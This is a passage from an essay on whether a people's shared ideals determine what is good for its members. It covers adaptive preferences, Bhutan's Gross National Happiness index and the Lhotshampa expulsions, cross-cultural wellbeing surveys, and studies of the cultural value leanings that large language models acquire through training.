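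In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and if we would expect her to change it in better ones. The preference of a woman who stays at home among friends, well fed and healthy, may not meet even the first criterion. A woman's refusal to see a doctor because the only doctors are men probably meets it, and we would then have to ask about the other two. Khader adds that people with such preferences are often giving up one good to keep another, and that anyone who wants to help should discuss the trade-off with them instead of assuming that they can't think for themselves.

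Suppose the woman goes away to university, works for ten years as an accountant in Bombay, and then returns to the shrine and the veil, knowing the alternatives. Elster can respect her choice, but only after ruling out that a disappointing career turned her against the city. Nussbaum can respect it as long as the woman can leave again. If she moves into a household where she needs permission to go out, she loses a capability, and Nussbaum has to count this as a deprivation however well the woman understood what she was doing. Her choice passes Khader's test even then, because she formed her preference with plenty of options and has shown that having them does not change her mind.

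On this point, Khader's test seems the best of the three. Its weakness is that it relies on what "we" expect someone to want in better conditions, and outsiders may expect her to want what they want themselves. Nobody has to guess what the woman who came back wants. Her choice is also much better evidence for her community's ideal than the agreement of a cousin who has never left, although the cousin may be just as sincere.

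### How Bhutan measures happiness

Researchers can study both problems together in Bhutan because its government has stated an ideal and regularly asks people how their lives compare with it. In the 1970s the fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, proposed that the country aim for what he called Gross National Happiness. The index that now measures it has nine domains. Living standards, health and education are common in measures of development. The other six are people's state of mind, use of time, culture, community, government and natural surroundings.

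The index described in *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains, and each domain's weight is divided among its indicators. Each indicator has a threshold of sufficiency, such as six years of schooling, eight hours of sleep or 26 healthy days in the past month. A person's score is the combined weight of the indicators on which she reaches the threshold. The index classes her as happy if her score is at least 66 percent and as not yet happy if it is lower.

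According to Karma Ura, the designers set the thresholds by consulting people and looking at international norms and national standards, and the thresholds are normative judgments. Middlebury's *What is 'Gross National Happiness?'* quotes their reasons for not demanding 100 percent: crop damage by wild animals does not affect people who live in towns, people value different things, and someone who lacks education or electricity may find another route to happiness.

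The formula for the whole country is

GNH = 1 − (*H* × *A*)

where *H* is the share of people who are not yet happy and *A* is their average shortfall, meaning the weighted share of indicators on which they miss the threshold. In 2022, 51.9 percent of people were not yet happy, and on average they missed the threshold on 42.1 percent of the indicators. Multiplying 0.519 by 0.421 gives about 0.219, and subtracting this from 1 gives the published figure of 0.781. The index rises when somebody crosses the 66 percent line or gets closer to it from below. It does not change when someone who is already above the line becomes better off. The method comes from the measurement of poverty, where it makes sense to ignore what happens to the rich.

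The latest published scores come from interviews with 11,052 people between April and July 2022. *Gross National Happiness*, by OPHI, the Oxford research group that works with the Bhutanese government's researchers, describes the rise in scores since 2010 as a sign of the country's commitment to happiness.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.781 |
| People classed as happy | 40.9% | 43.4% | 48.1% |
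| People who reach the threshold for etiquette | 60.2% | 43.2% | 31.0% |

The index measures people's circumstances as well as whether they feel content. In 2022, 81.5 percent of people reached the threshold for satisfaction with their lives, but fewer than half counted as happy under the index. Including circumstances gives some protection against adaptation, much as Nussbaum's list does. The index will record that a farmer never went to school even if she is perfectly satisfied.

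### Etiquette as an indicator

The last row of the table concerns driglam namzha, a traditional code of etiquette and conduct that covers things like how to dress, bow and behave before superiors. It belongs to the culture domain, along with artisan skills, attendance at festivals and fluency in one's mother tongue. It has a fifth of that domain's weight, or 1/45 (about 2.2 percent) of the weight of the whole index.

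To reach the threshold, a person must call the code important and say that its practice has been getting stronger in recent years. The second condition explains why the figure has fallen by almost half. In 2022, 91.3 percent of people said that the code was very important and another 7.2 percent that it was important, nearly the same as in 2015. But the share who thought it was getting stronger had dropped from 43.3 to 30.1 percent. An old man who loves the code but thinks young people neglect it would therefore miss the threshold.

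A person can count as happy without endorsing the code, since she can make up the 2.2 percent elsewhere, but in some cases endorsement decides the result. Two neighbours might live alike in every other respect and each score 65 percent without the code. One calls the code important and thinks it is getting stronger, so she scores about 67 percent and counts as happy. The other thinks people should dress and bow as they like, and counts as not yet happy. Schooling plausibly makes a life better whether or not one approves of it, but the index also counts agreement with an official ideal as part of a person's happiness, which is hard to justify unless she already lives by that ideal.

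### The Lhotshampa

The code grew up in the monasteries and fortresses of the Buddhist north, but the government imposed it on the Lhotshampa too, who live in the south, speak Nepali and are mostly Hindu. In the late 1980s the government adopted a policy known as "One Nation, One People". A royal decree of 1989 made driglam namzha compulsory and required citizens to wear northern dress in public, a robe called the *gho* for men and the *kira* for women. The same year, schools stopped teaching Nepali. Meanwhile, census officials in the south asked residents to prove that they had lived in Bhutan in 1958, often with a tax receipt, and classed many who could not as illegal immigrants. Large protests followed in 1990, and over the next few years tens of thousands of Lhotshampa left. The refugee camps in eastern Nepal eventually held more than 100,000 people.

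The government said that many people in the south had recently come from Nepal and India to find work, without any right to stay, and that a small country needed a common dress and language to survive. It had watched neighbouring Sikkim, where Nepali speakers had become the majority, lose its monarchy and join India in 1975. It pointed out that the dress rule applied to every ethnic group, and said that a third language had overburdened the schools. It blamed the violence of 1990 on militants who attacked officials and public buildings. It maintained that most of those who left had sold their land and emigrated by choice, although the king had travelled south to ask people to stay.

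Human rights organizations give a different account. Amnesty International reported in 1992 that the security forces had arrested Nepali speakers arbitrarily and had tortured and raped some of them. Human Rights Watch, in *Last Hope* (2007), described a campaign that deprived Lhotshampa of their citizenship and drove them out. Many refugees said that officials had made them sign forms saying they were leaving voluntarily.

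In 2003 Bhutan and Nepal announced the results of a joint check of one camp with about 12,000 residents. They classed some 70 percent as voluntary emigrants, about a quarter as people who had never been Bhutanese, and only 2 or 3 percent as citizens whom Bhutan had evicted by force. Human rights groups objected that no independent observers had been present. If people signed the emigration forms under threat, a check that relied on those forms would wrongly count them as voluntary emigrants. Even by the two governments' count, several hundred of the camp's residents were citizens whom Bhutan had expelled. Since 2007 other countries, above all the United States, have taken in most of the refugees.

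Narayan's point about selective labels applies here. English, a foreign language, had been the main language of Bhutanese schools since the 1960s and remained so, yet the government treated Nepali, which families in the south had spoken for generations, as the danger to national identity. Many who grew up with the northerners' code may well have sincerely held it as an ideal. But the decree imposed it on the whole people, and many who disagreed were soon no longer in the country to object.

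### Who is left to answer

This limits what we can learn about endorsement from the index, because its first full survey took place in 2010, long after the departures. Suppose that 20 people in a community of 100 reject its code, and 15 of them leave. A survey of the remaining 85 would show 94 percent acceptance, up from 80 percent, although no one had changed their mind. In 2022, 98.5 percent of Bhutanese called driglam namzha important or very important, but those surveyed were the people who had stayed and their children.

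Some of those who stayed are Lhotshampa. In the 2022 sample, 12.2 percent of people were Hindu, but Ura and colleagues do not give index scores by religion or ethnic group, as they do by district, sex, age, marital status and occupation. District scores are a poor substitute because they do not separate the Lhotshampa from their neighbours. In the south, Dagana is among the best-performing districts and Samtse among the worst. The index is fair to Nepali speakers in one respect, because it counts a person who can read and write only Nepali as literate.

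Ninety-four interviewers from Desuung, a national service programme, asked the questions face to face, so someone who thought the code unimportant might reasonably hesitate to say so. On another question, only 55.6 percent of people answered "yes, definitely" or "yes, maybe" about all seven listed rights, which include freedom of speech and freedom from discrimination. Praise for an official code is weaker evidence when the respondent doubts that she may speak freely.

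The survey is a good way to find out who has too little schooling, income or sleep, and whether people think the code is losing influence. It has no question about whether they would follow the code if they could ignore it without consequences, which is what Elster and Khader would want to know. A Bhutanese nurse in Perth who wears a *kira* to a festival, when nobody would mind if she wore jeans, shows us more about her attachment to it than she could have told an interviewer at home.

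## How far do peoples differ in what they count as a good life?

The nurse in Perth shows what one Bhutanese person cares about when nobody is checking. To compare whole peoples, researchers have to ask thousands of strangers the same questions, and the results depend heavily on which questions they ask. What a woman would choose for herself may differ from her idea of a perfect person, and neither shows how well she thinks her life is going.

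### Choosing an amount of happiness

Economists have often assumed that people would want as much of every good thing as they could get if nothing stood in their way. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested this in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018) by asking people to imagine that they could have whatever they liked. They questioned 2,392 adults in nine countries and territories, and then 5,650 adults in 27, not counting those who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 100 meant only happiness and no sadness ever. Participants also gave their ideal IQ and how long they wanted to live, first if they aged normally and then if a pill kept them young.

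Most people chose ideals well below the maximum, and the averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness without any sadness. The median person wanted to live to 90, or to 120 with the pill, and only 29 percent wanted to live forever.

These answers count against the idea that everyone wants as much pleasure as possible. But a hedonist about what is good can say that people who ask for some sadness are mistaken, or that they want it because they expect the contrast to make the rest of life more enjoyable.

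Hornsey and his colleagues expected people to set lower ceilings in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions teach that good and bad occur together, that no state lasts, and that a person is connected to others. In the larger study, the average ideal for the five goods was 71.8 in the six holistic countries and territories and 78.2 elsewhere. After allowing for country, age, sex, income, education and politics, the gap was about 0.39 of a standard deviation. If answers follow a normal distribution, a random person from a non-holistic country would want more than one from a holistic country about 61 percent of the time. With the pill, the median person wanted to live to 100 in the holistic countries and 150 in the others.

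The two groups of countries also overlap. The average ideal in China was 78.7, higher than in France (74.7), Sweden (73.6), Germany (72.2) or Poland (72.0). The Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian but mostly Christian and mostly Muslim, had some of the highest averages, which also counts against the idea of shared "Asian values". A country's religious and philosophical traditions predicted its ideals better than its continent or its level of collectivism did. But Hornsey and colleagues classified countries by tradition and did not measure how anyone thinks, so something else that the holistic countries share could be the cause.

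They also asked how much morality, equality of opportunity, freedom and six other things people wanted in their society, and the two groups did not reliably differ overall. In the second study, people in non-holistic countries wanted more freedom in society, the issue Lee Kuan Yew and his critics were arguing about. But the gap was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the first study had found no reliable difference on this question.

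### The perfect person's satisfaction

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) combined two surveys covering nearly 20,000 people in more than 60 countries. Participants filled in a standard life-satisfaction questionnaire, first for themselves and then as they thought an ideal or perfect person would. The more Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) a country was, the more satisfied its people thought the perfect person would be. The correlation across countries was 0.56, and 0.51 after controlling for people's own satisfaction.

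In the larger survey, 97 percent of people wanted the perfect person to be at least a little happy, but only about 15 percent chose the maximum. In Germany, 86 percent thought the ideal was to be at least very happy. In Bhutan, whose government has made happiness a national aim, more than 80 percent set the ideal lower than that. If we picked one German and one Bhutanese at random, only the German would choose at least "very happy" about 70 percent of the time, and only the Bhutanese would about 3 percent of the time.

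Krys and colleagues found a difference of 1.93 standard deviations between northwestern Europe and the rest of the world, but they were comparing the averages of countries, which vary much less than individual people do. The two regions averaged 7.45 and 6.51 on a nine-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, for example, the same gap would be only about half a standard deviation. We therefore can't compare 1.93 with Hornsey's 0.39 and conclude that Krys found a difference five times as large.

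Krys and his colleagues suggest that the cause is partly ecological. The Gulf Stream gives northwestern Europe mild winters and reliable rain, and its people have historically suffered less from infectious diseases and natural disasters than people in many other places. The researchers suggest that because these people worried less about survival, they were freer to make happiness an aim. Across countries, a measure of these conditions correlated with ideal satisfaction at 0.53. But the Danes, Dutch and British are neighbours who have traded, intermarried and read one another's books for centuries, so they are not independent tests of a theory about climate. Their wealth or Protestantism might also explain the pattern, and the researchers accept that their evidence is only correlational.

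The results are also hard to reconcile with Hornsey's. In Hornsey's data, Germans and Swedes had fairly modest ideals, while Mexicans and Brazilians had the highest of all. In Krys's, northwestern Europeans had the highest ideals and Latin Americans significantly lower ones. People were probably answering different questions, since whole countries are unlikely to have changed places within a few years. Hornsey asked what people would choose for themselves, and asked about health and freedom as well as happiness. A German might think that a perfect person would be completely satisfied with life, having nothing to regret, and still want some sorrow in her own.

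Krys and his colleagues admit they do not know whether people described the person they would like to be or the person they thought they ought to be. As we saw, an ideal used to judge a life has to include who a person thinks they ought to be, and neither survey measures that separately.

### How people say they are doing

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey, covers 202,898 adults in 22 countries, most of whom took part in 2023. Participants rated their own lives from 0 to 10 on twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. Without the two questions about money, Indonesia (8.47) and Mexico (8.19) had the highest averages, and Japan (5.93), Turkey (6.59) and the United Kingdom (6.88) had the lowest. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives.

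These figures show how people rate their lives on a list that researchers drew up, but not whether they would have chosen that list themselves. A monk who thinks friendship is a distraction gets a lower score if he is not content with his friendships. VanderWeele and colleagues consulted scholars from many countries about the questions, and they argue that cultures agree enough about what is good for a shared list to be a reasonable starting point. That seems fair as a way to begin measuring, but it assumes part of the answer to how far cultures differ about what is good.

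Even when people are scored on the same list, the factors associated with a high score vary by country. People who attend religious services more than once a week scored 2.33 points higher than people who never attend in Hong Kong, but only 0.15 points higher in India. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. These findings don't show that worship or marriage causes the difference, but they suggest that advice about how to live well in one country may not apply as well in another, even if people in both agree about what living well is.

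The study follows the same people from year to year. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes its second and third waves, and a fourth is under way. Mainland China is now included. Of the original participants, 62.0 percent answered the second survey and 53.6 percent the third, though the third-wave figure was 85.3 percent in China and 12.9 percent in Hong Kong. People who missed the second survey were younger and less educated on average than those who answered it. Statisticians can give more weight to the young and less educated people who remain, but this corrects for the losses only if those people resemble the ones who left. We met the same difficulty in Bhutan.

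The most useful addition for our question is a short supplementary survey that asked people how much they valued the different parts of flourishing. Padgett and colleagues describe these questions but do not report the answers. According to Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026), anyone can now use the first two waves without registering. Researchers should therefore be able to check whether Indonesians, for example, do well in the parts of flourishing they value.

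### When the same number means different things

A score of 6 may not mean the same thing in Osaka as in Jakarta, because people differ in how they use a scale, whatever the question is about. Some prefer the middle, some choose the ends, and some tend to agree with any statement they read. Psychologists call these habits response styles. If most people in one country avoid the ends of the scale, they will seem to have moderate ideals even if they want the same things as everyone else.

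Response styles, such as a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, probably do not explain away the main findings, though they could easily make a difference look larger or smaller than it is. The Japanese still had low scores on questions with only two possible answers, which have no middle to choose. Hornsey and colleagues asked for years of life and IQ as plain numbers and found the same kind of difference as on the scales, though for IQ it was weak in the second study. They also point out that a general habit of choosing the middle would have lowered people's ideals for society as much as their ideals for themselves. Krys and colleagues note that northwestern Europeans had the highest ideals even though they choose extreme answers less often than people in most other places.

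Translation is harder to check. In a common method, one translator translates the question from English, a second translates it back, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches plain errors but can miss a difference in what a word suggests. The German *Glück*, for instance, means luck as well as happiness, and a sensible person might want less than a hundred percent of something that depends on luck. VanderWeele and his colleagues warn against treating their ordered list of countries as a ranking, partly for this reason.

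### A tenth of the variation

In "Whence Differences in Value Priorities?" (2011), Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz measured how much of the variation in people's values lies between countries and how much within them. They used three sets of surveys, the largest covering 62 countries and more than 80,000 people. For most values, differences between countries made up only about a tenth of the total variation. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with independence, close relationships and competence. Only values to do with conformity differed between countries in the way we would expect if each culture had its own shared view.

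Suppose that the country people live in explains 10 percent of the variance in how much they value obedience. If we set the total variance at 1, then 0.1 lies between countries and 0.9 within them.

1. The standard deviation between countries is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32.
2. Take one country that is one such standard deviation above the overall mean and another that is one below it. Their averages are about 0.63 apart.
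3. Pick one person at random from each country. The difference between two such people has a variance of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and so a standard deviation of about 1.34.
4. The gap between the averages is 0.63 ÷ 1.34, or about 0.47 of that standard deviation. If the values follow a normal distribution, the person from the higher country values obedience more about 68 percent of the time.

If we picked one person from each country and guessed from nationality alone which of them valued obedience more, we would be wrong nearly a third of the time. About a quarter of the people in the country with the lower average value obedience more than the average person in the other. But if we picked a hundred people from each country and guessed which group valued obedience more on average, we would almost always be right. A ministry writing one curriculum for millions of children might therefore reasonably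 take account of the difference, but a teacher should give it very little weight with a single foreign pupil.

In general, if ρ is the share of the variance that lies between countries, the chance is

*P* = Φ(√(2ρ / (1 − ρ)))

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. When ρ is 0.1, *P* is 0.68. Krys and colleagues report that country explains as much as half of the variance in how important people say religion is. Answers about religion are unlikely to follow a normal distribution very closely, but if they did, *P* would be about 0.92. Somebody who says that cultures hardly differ has probably not asked about God.

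The Global Flourishing Study is much nearer to the first case. From its published averages and standard deviations, we estimate that about 11 percent of the variance in flourishing lies between countries, leaving out the questions about money and weighting each country equally. Some pairs of countries are still very far apart, while others are almost identical. On the same assumption about distributions, a randomly chosen Indonesian reports a better life than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 87 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen American reports a better life than a randomly chosen Swede about 52 percent of the time.

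### Is there a national type?

People often describe nations as if they were persons, calling the English reserved and the Italians warm. Antonio Terracciano and colleagues tested such descriptions in "National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures" (2005). They asked 3,989 people to describe a typical member of their own culture on 30 traits, then compared these descriptions with average personality scores from the same cultures. The scores came from people's descriptions of themselves and of others they knew.

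People within a culture largely agreed about its typical member, but on the whole their descriptions were unrelated to the measured averages. Canadians thought the typical Canadian was submissive, and Americans thought the typical American was very assertive, but the two nations had almost the same assertiveness scores.

In 2008, Steven Heine and colleagues measured countries' conscientiousness by behaviour, such as how accurate their public clocks were, how fast people walked and how quickly postal clerks worked. Beliefs about national character matched this evidence better than people's ratings of themselves did, probably because people rate themselves against their neighbours. A Swiss woman who is sometimes two minutes late may call herself unpunctual because everyone she knows arrives early. If all the Swiss rate themselves this way, their average won't show how punctual they are. Terracciano's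 personality scores may therefore be a poor measure of what nations are like, at least for some traits.

A people's national type, the character it holds up as its own, need not match the average character of its members. Terracciano found that members of a culture can share a clear picture of themselves whether or not it is accurate, so there is a shared self-conception to study. But he asked what a typical member is like, not what a good one would be like, and someone who calls his countrymen submissive may be criticizing them.

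### Does it help to fit in?

If a people's ideal partly determines what is good for those who live by it, we might expect people who fit their culture to do better than people who don't. C. Ashley Fulmer and colleagues (2010) looked for this effect among more than 7,000 people in 28 societies. Extraverts were generally happier and had higher self-esteem, and the advantage was greater where extraverts were more common. The researchers concluded that a culture can amplify the benefits of a trait its members share.

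This concerns what is common in a culture, though, not what its people admire. In 2020, Jochen Gebauer and colleagues studied the fit between people and cultures in a much larger sample, using self-reports from more than 2.6 million people in 102 countries. Fitting in helped warm and conscientious people more than others. People low in warmth but high in assertiveness gained nothing from it, and some kinds of people did worse.

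When fitting in does help, the reason is also unclear. People who resemble their neighbours find friends more easily and attract less scorn, so a hedonist can explain the benefit without supposing that the shared ideal has any authority. To support the membership claim, we would need evidence that people who sincerely live by the ideal gain something that people who merely go along with it do not, and these studies did not separate the two groups.

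The best-known evidence about whole communities comes from Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde's (1998) study of youth suicide in almost 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. The overall rate was far higher than among other young people in the province, but more than half of the communities had no youth suicides. Chandler and Lalonde recorded whether each community had six things they took as signs of cultural continuity: a degree of self-government, a history of pursuing land claims, buildings set aside for cultural use, and control over schools, health services, and police and fire services. The youth suicide rate was about 137 per 100,000 a year in communities with none of the six, while communities with all six had no youth suicides in the period.

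Chandler and Lalonde found much the same pattern in data from 1993 to 2000. With Darcy Hallett (2007), they also reported that the rate was about six times higher in communities where fewer than half the members could hold a conversation in their own language than in those where most could.

These communities are small, so their individual rates are unreliable. In a village with a hundred young people, a single suicide in six years gives a rate of about 167 per 100,000 a year, and without it the rate would be zero. Pooling the villages makes the rates more reliable but doesn't establish cause. Self-government might protect young people, communities with fewer troubles might find it easier to win self-government, or good leadership might produce both. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Most Inuit in Nunavut speak their own language, and since 1999 they have formed the majority in a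 territory with its own government, yet its suicide rate has remained many times that of Canada as a whole.

Even if the effect is real, it concerns a community's control over its own life rather than its members' obedience to an ideal. A band that runs its own school can teach children to question its customs. The findings fit Kymlicka's view that people need a secure culture in which to choose, and Lear's account of what the Crow lost, at least as well as they fit the view that people should live in the way their neighbours admire.

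### From what people value to what is good

Some of these findings bear on the evidence claim. If people in dozens of countries, with different religions and histories, all give great weight to independence and close relationships, that is a reason to think these things are good, because so many peoples are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately. A single people's ideal has less support of this kind, since its members learned it from one another. People's answers are also better evidence when they know about what they are judging. Nobody in Hornsey's study had lived to 150, so the median wish to do so is mainly evidence of how people imagine living that long.

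Variation within countries matters most for the membership claim, because an average does not show which people live by an ideal. If a fifth of a people reject the ideal, then on this view it may determine nothing about what is good for that fifth, even though they are citizens and speak the language. A defender of the claim would have to ask individuals what they care about and how they live, and would often find that these depend more on their trade or church than on their country.

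The source claim requires a people to have a definite ideal, and surveys do not provide one. South Korea's average of 64.4 in Hornsey's study need not be the ideal of any particular Korean. A defender might say that a people's ideal is found in its stories and institutions, not in its average survey answer. That is reasonable, but it means we cannot learn from surveys what is good for the people's members.

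The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, told the Japanese government to act because Japanese students reported lower satisfaction with life than students elsewhere. Krys and colleagues object that the OECD's experts never asked whether the Japanese want to be as satisfied as other people do. If Japanese ideals are more modest, the students may be closer to what they want than their scores suggest. On the source claim, that would settle the matter, because nobody can fall short of a standard that his people do not have. But a modest ideal may itself be an adaptation to long hours and hard examinations. Nor does a preference for moderate happiness make loneliness good, and in the Global Flourishing Study, Japanese adults had the lowest scores of any country for having an intimate friend and for having people to rely on.

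Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. His critics answered that "desirable" means worth desiring, and that people desire plenty of things that are not. An interviewer who found that 95 percent of people in Sparta, Helots included, thought Helots should serve would have learned what people there believed, but not whether it was good for Helots to serve.

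To infer what is good from what people think is good, we need a premise about how the two are related, and the three claims are different versions of that premise. Most Bhutanese think a perfect person would be less than very happy. If the evidence claim is right, this gives a contented German some reason to wonder whether he is missing something. If the membership claim is right, moderate contentment may be part of living well for a Bhutanese who shares the ideal, and the German can ignore it. If the source claim is right, moderate contentment is best for every Bhutanese, including the one in five who told the researchers otherwise. A larger sample would make the percentage more precise, but the result would still be consistent with all three claims.

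## What do AI systems now learn about peoples' ideals?

Researchers now ask AI systems, as well as people, the questions in the World Values Survey. Most of these tests use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model's answer about God or obedience may look like a German's or an Indonesian's, but the model did not grow up in either country, so we need to know where the answer came from to interpret it.

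### Four sources of an outlook

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web and most of it in English. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with the attitudes that usually accompany them. If most stories about a daughter who leaves home to become a singer present her favorably, the model will tend to do the same when it continues such a story. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) suggests that the training text of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reflected American norms, and that these norms could replace the values in a text the model was reworking.

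Next, people compare several answers to the same request. A second program learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. This can turn a modest majority into something close to unanimity. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply about faith, and others a secular one about giving herself time. Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer the secular reply and that the untrained model gives each reply equally often. If the usual kind of training fully succeeds, the odds of the secular reply become

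odds = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives the secular reply 98 percent of the time. Nobody had to decide that the other 40 percent of raters were wrong.

Some developers also write down principles for their models to follow. In 2023 the American company Anthropic published a list for its model Claude. The list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included a principle favoring answers unlikely to offend people from non-Western traditions. In training, the model revises its drafts to fit such principles and uses them to choose between pairs of answers. These choices replace some human ratings.

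Finally, anyone who uses the model can add instructions, for example to answer as an Egyptian would. A company can place such instructions ahead of every conversation, where its customers don't see them. The model's answer to a survey question reflects all four sources and does not show which is responsible.

### Do the answers hold still?

Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in many countries. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and on another from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In both studies, the models' answers tended to resemble those of people in Western countries.

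Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked whether such results describe the models or only the tests. They gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Sometimes they reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the countries' averages lie close together, the test was not steady enough to tell them apart.

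Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o favoured some nationalities when it had to choose between lives in two countries, but when they added "no preference" as an option, it chose that every time.

Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With one prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from the national averages as those averages were from one another. With an optimized prompt, they were about twice as far. Part of this gap probably arises because a national figure averages many people's answers, whereas a model picks one option per question. A single Jordanian's answers might also be further from the Jordanian average than the Turkish average is.

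Later studies disagree about how much of the original finding holds. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions, in 30 wordings, to twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, as far as some countries are from each other. In 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that they could assess, the variation from rewording and chance was larger than the typical difference between models.

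That ratio would be high if all twelve models had exactly the same outlook, however steady each model was, because the difference between them would be close to zero. The result is therefore a reason not to rank the models, but it isn't evidence against a lean they share. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expression half.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that even rankings of models by their values can be fairly stable. It tested twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. One choice was more secular, or put personal freedom and equality ahead of obedience. The models chose it about 80 percent of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but only 57 percent when acting for a user. Yet their ranking by how often they chose it changed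 less than chance would predict across roles, topics, languages and randomness settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, although models in the middle of the ranking moved by as many as 14 places.

The secular or freer option nearly always came second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of its size. With that reservation, we can say that some models lean further than others in a direction most of them share, but not that a particular model stands next to Sweden.

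### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Most people ask models for help with things like a letter or a holiday, rather than for the opinions that surveys measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared replies that reflected different values. Each of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India saw 20 of the requests and chose the replies they liked best. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed.

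Within every country, people's preferences spread widely around a balanced middle. In English, the scores of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41 percent of people's scores. Each person's position rests on at most about fourteen choices, so some of the spread among people is due to chance, but chance would not put every model on the same side. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

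This affects what models can learn in later training, because developers usually ask raters to choose among answers that models have written. On average, only 15 percent of the models' sets of four answers included a traditional reply, so a rater who wanted one usually had none to choose. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent, which suggests the models could write such replies but seldom did unless asked.

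### Knowing what a country thinks

A model can describe an outlook that its own answers don't reflect, as an atheist can explain what Catholics believe. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' descriptions of different countries clustered near the middle of the scales. Newer models do better, at least on the World Values Survey. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions. On a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the center, the models placed countries an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed position. When the prompt named no country, the error was 0.49 to 0.62 units.

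However, the models' picture is out of date. It best matched surveys taken before the latest one, with a lag that ranged from 4.5 years for Gemini to 7 years for Claude, and naming the year in the prompt did not help. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured between 45 and 68 percent of the change. Six other countries, including Japan and India, had reversed direction, and the models reproduced only 4 of the 24 possible reversals. A model may therefore repeat views that a people has recently given up, and the members who argued for the change would have the most reason to object.

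How closely a model's answers match those of a country's people also depends on how the user asks. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared several ways of mentioning a country to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. At baseline, GPT-5.4's answers differed from people's by about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap fell to 0.31 when the model was asked to answer as someone from the country, and to 0.27 when it was asked to predict what such a person would say. Gemini and Qwen showed the same order, while Claude did about equally well with either instruction. Merely asking in the local language moved three of the four models slightly further from the people who speak it.

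### What an average answer leaves out

A model that perfectly matched a country's average survey answers would still not have learned the people's ideal, partly because few of the questions are about ideals. Respondents say how happy they are, how proud they are of their country, and whether they would sign a petition. The question closest to a national type is which qualities children should learn at home, such as independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. If the islanders ticked "determination", a model would still learn very little about their captains.

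Survey answers also come without reasons. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where a man may stake much of a year's income at even odds on a clearly outmatched bird. Someone who recorded only the bets would think him reckless, but Geertz found that he was standing by his allies and saving face. Survey answers can mislead in the same way. One mother might want obedient children because her faith requires it, and another because the road outside is dangerous. If the town built a footbridge over the road, the second mother might change her answer, but a system that had learned only the answers could not predict that.

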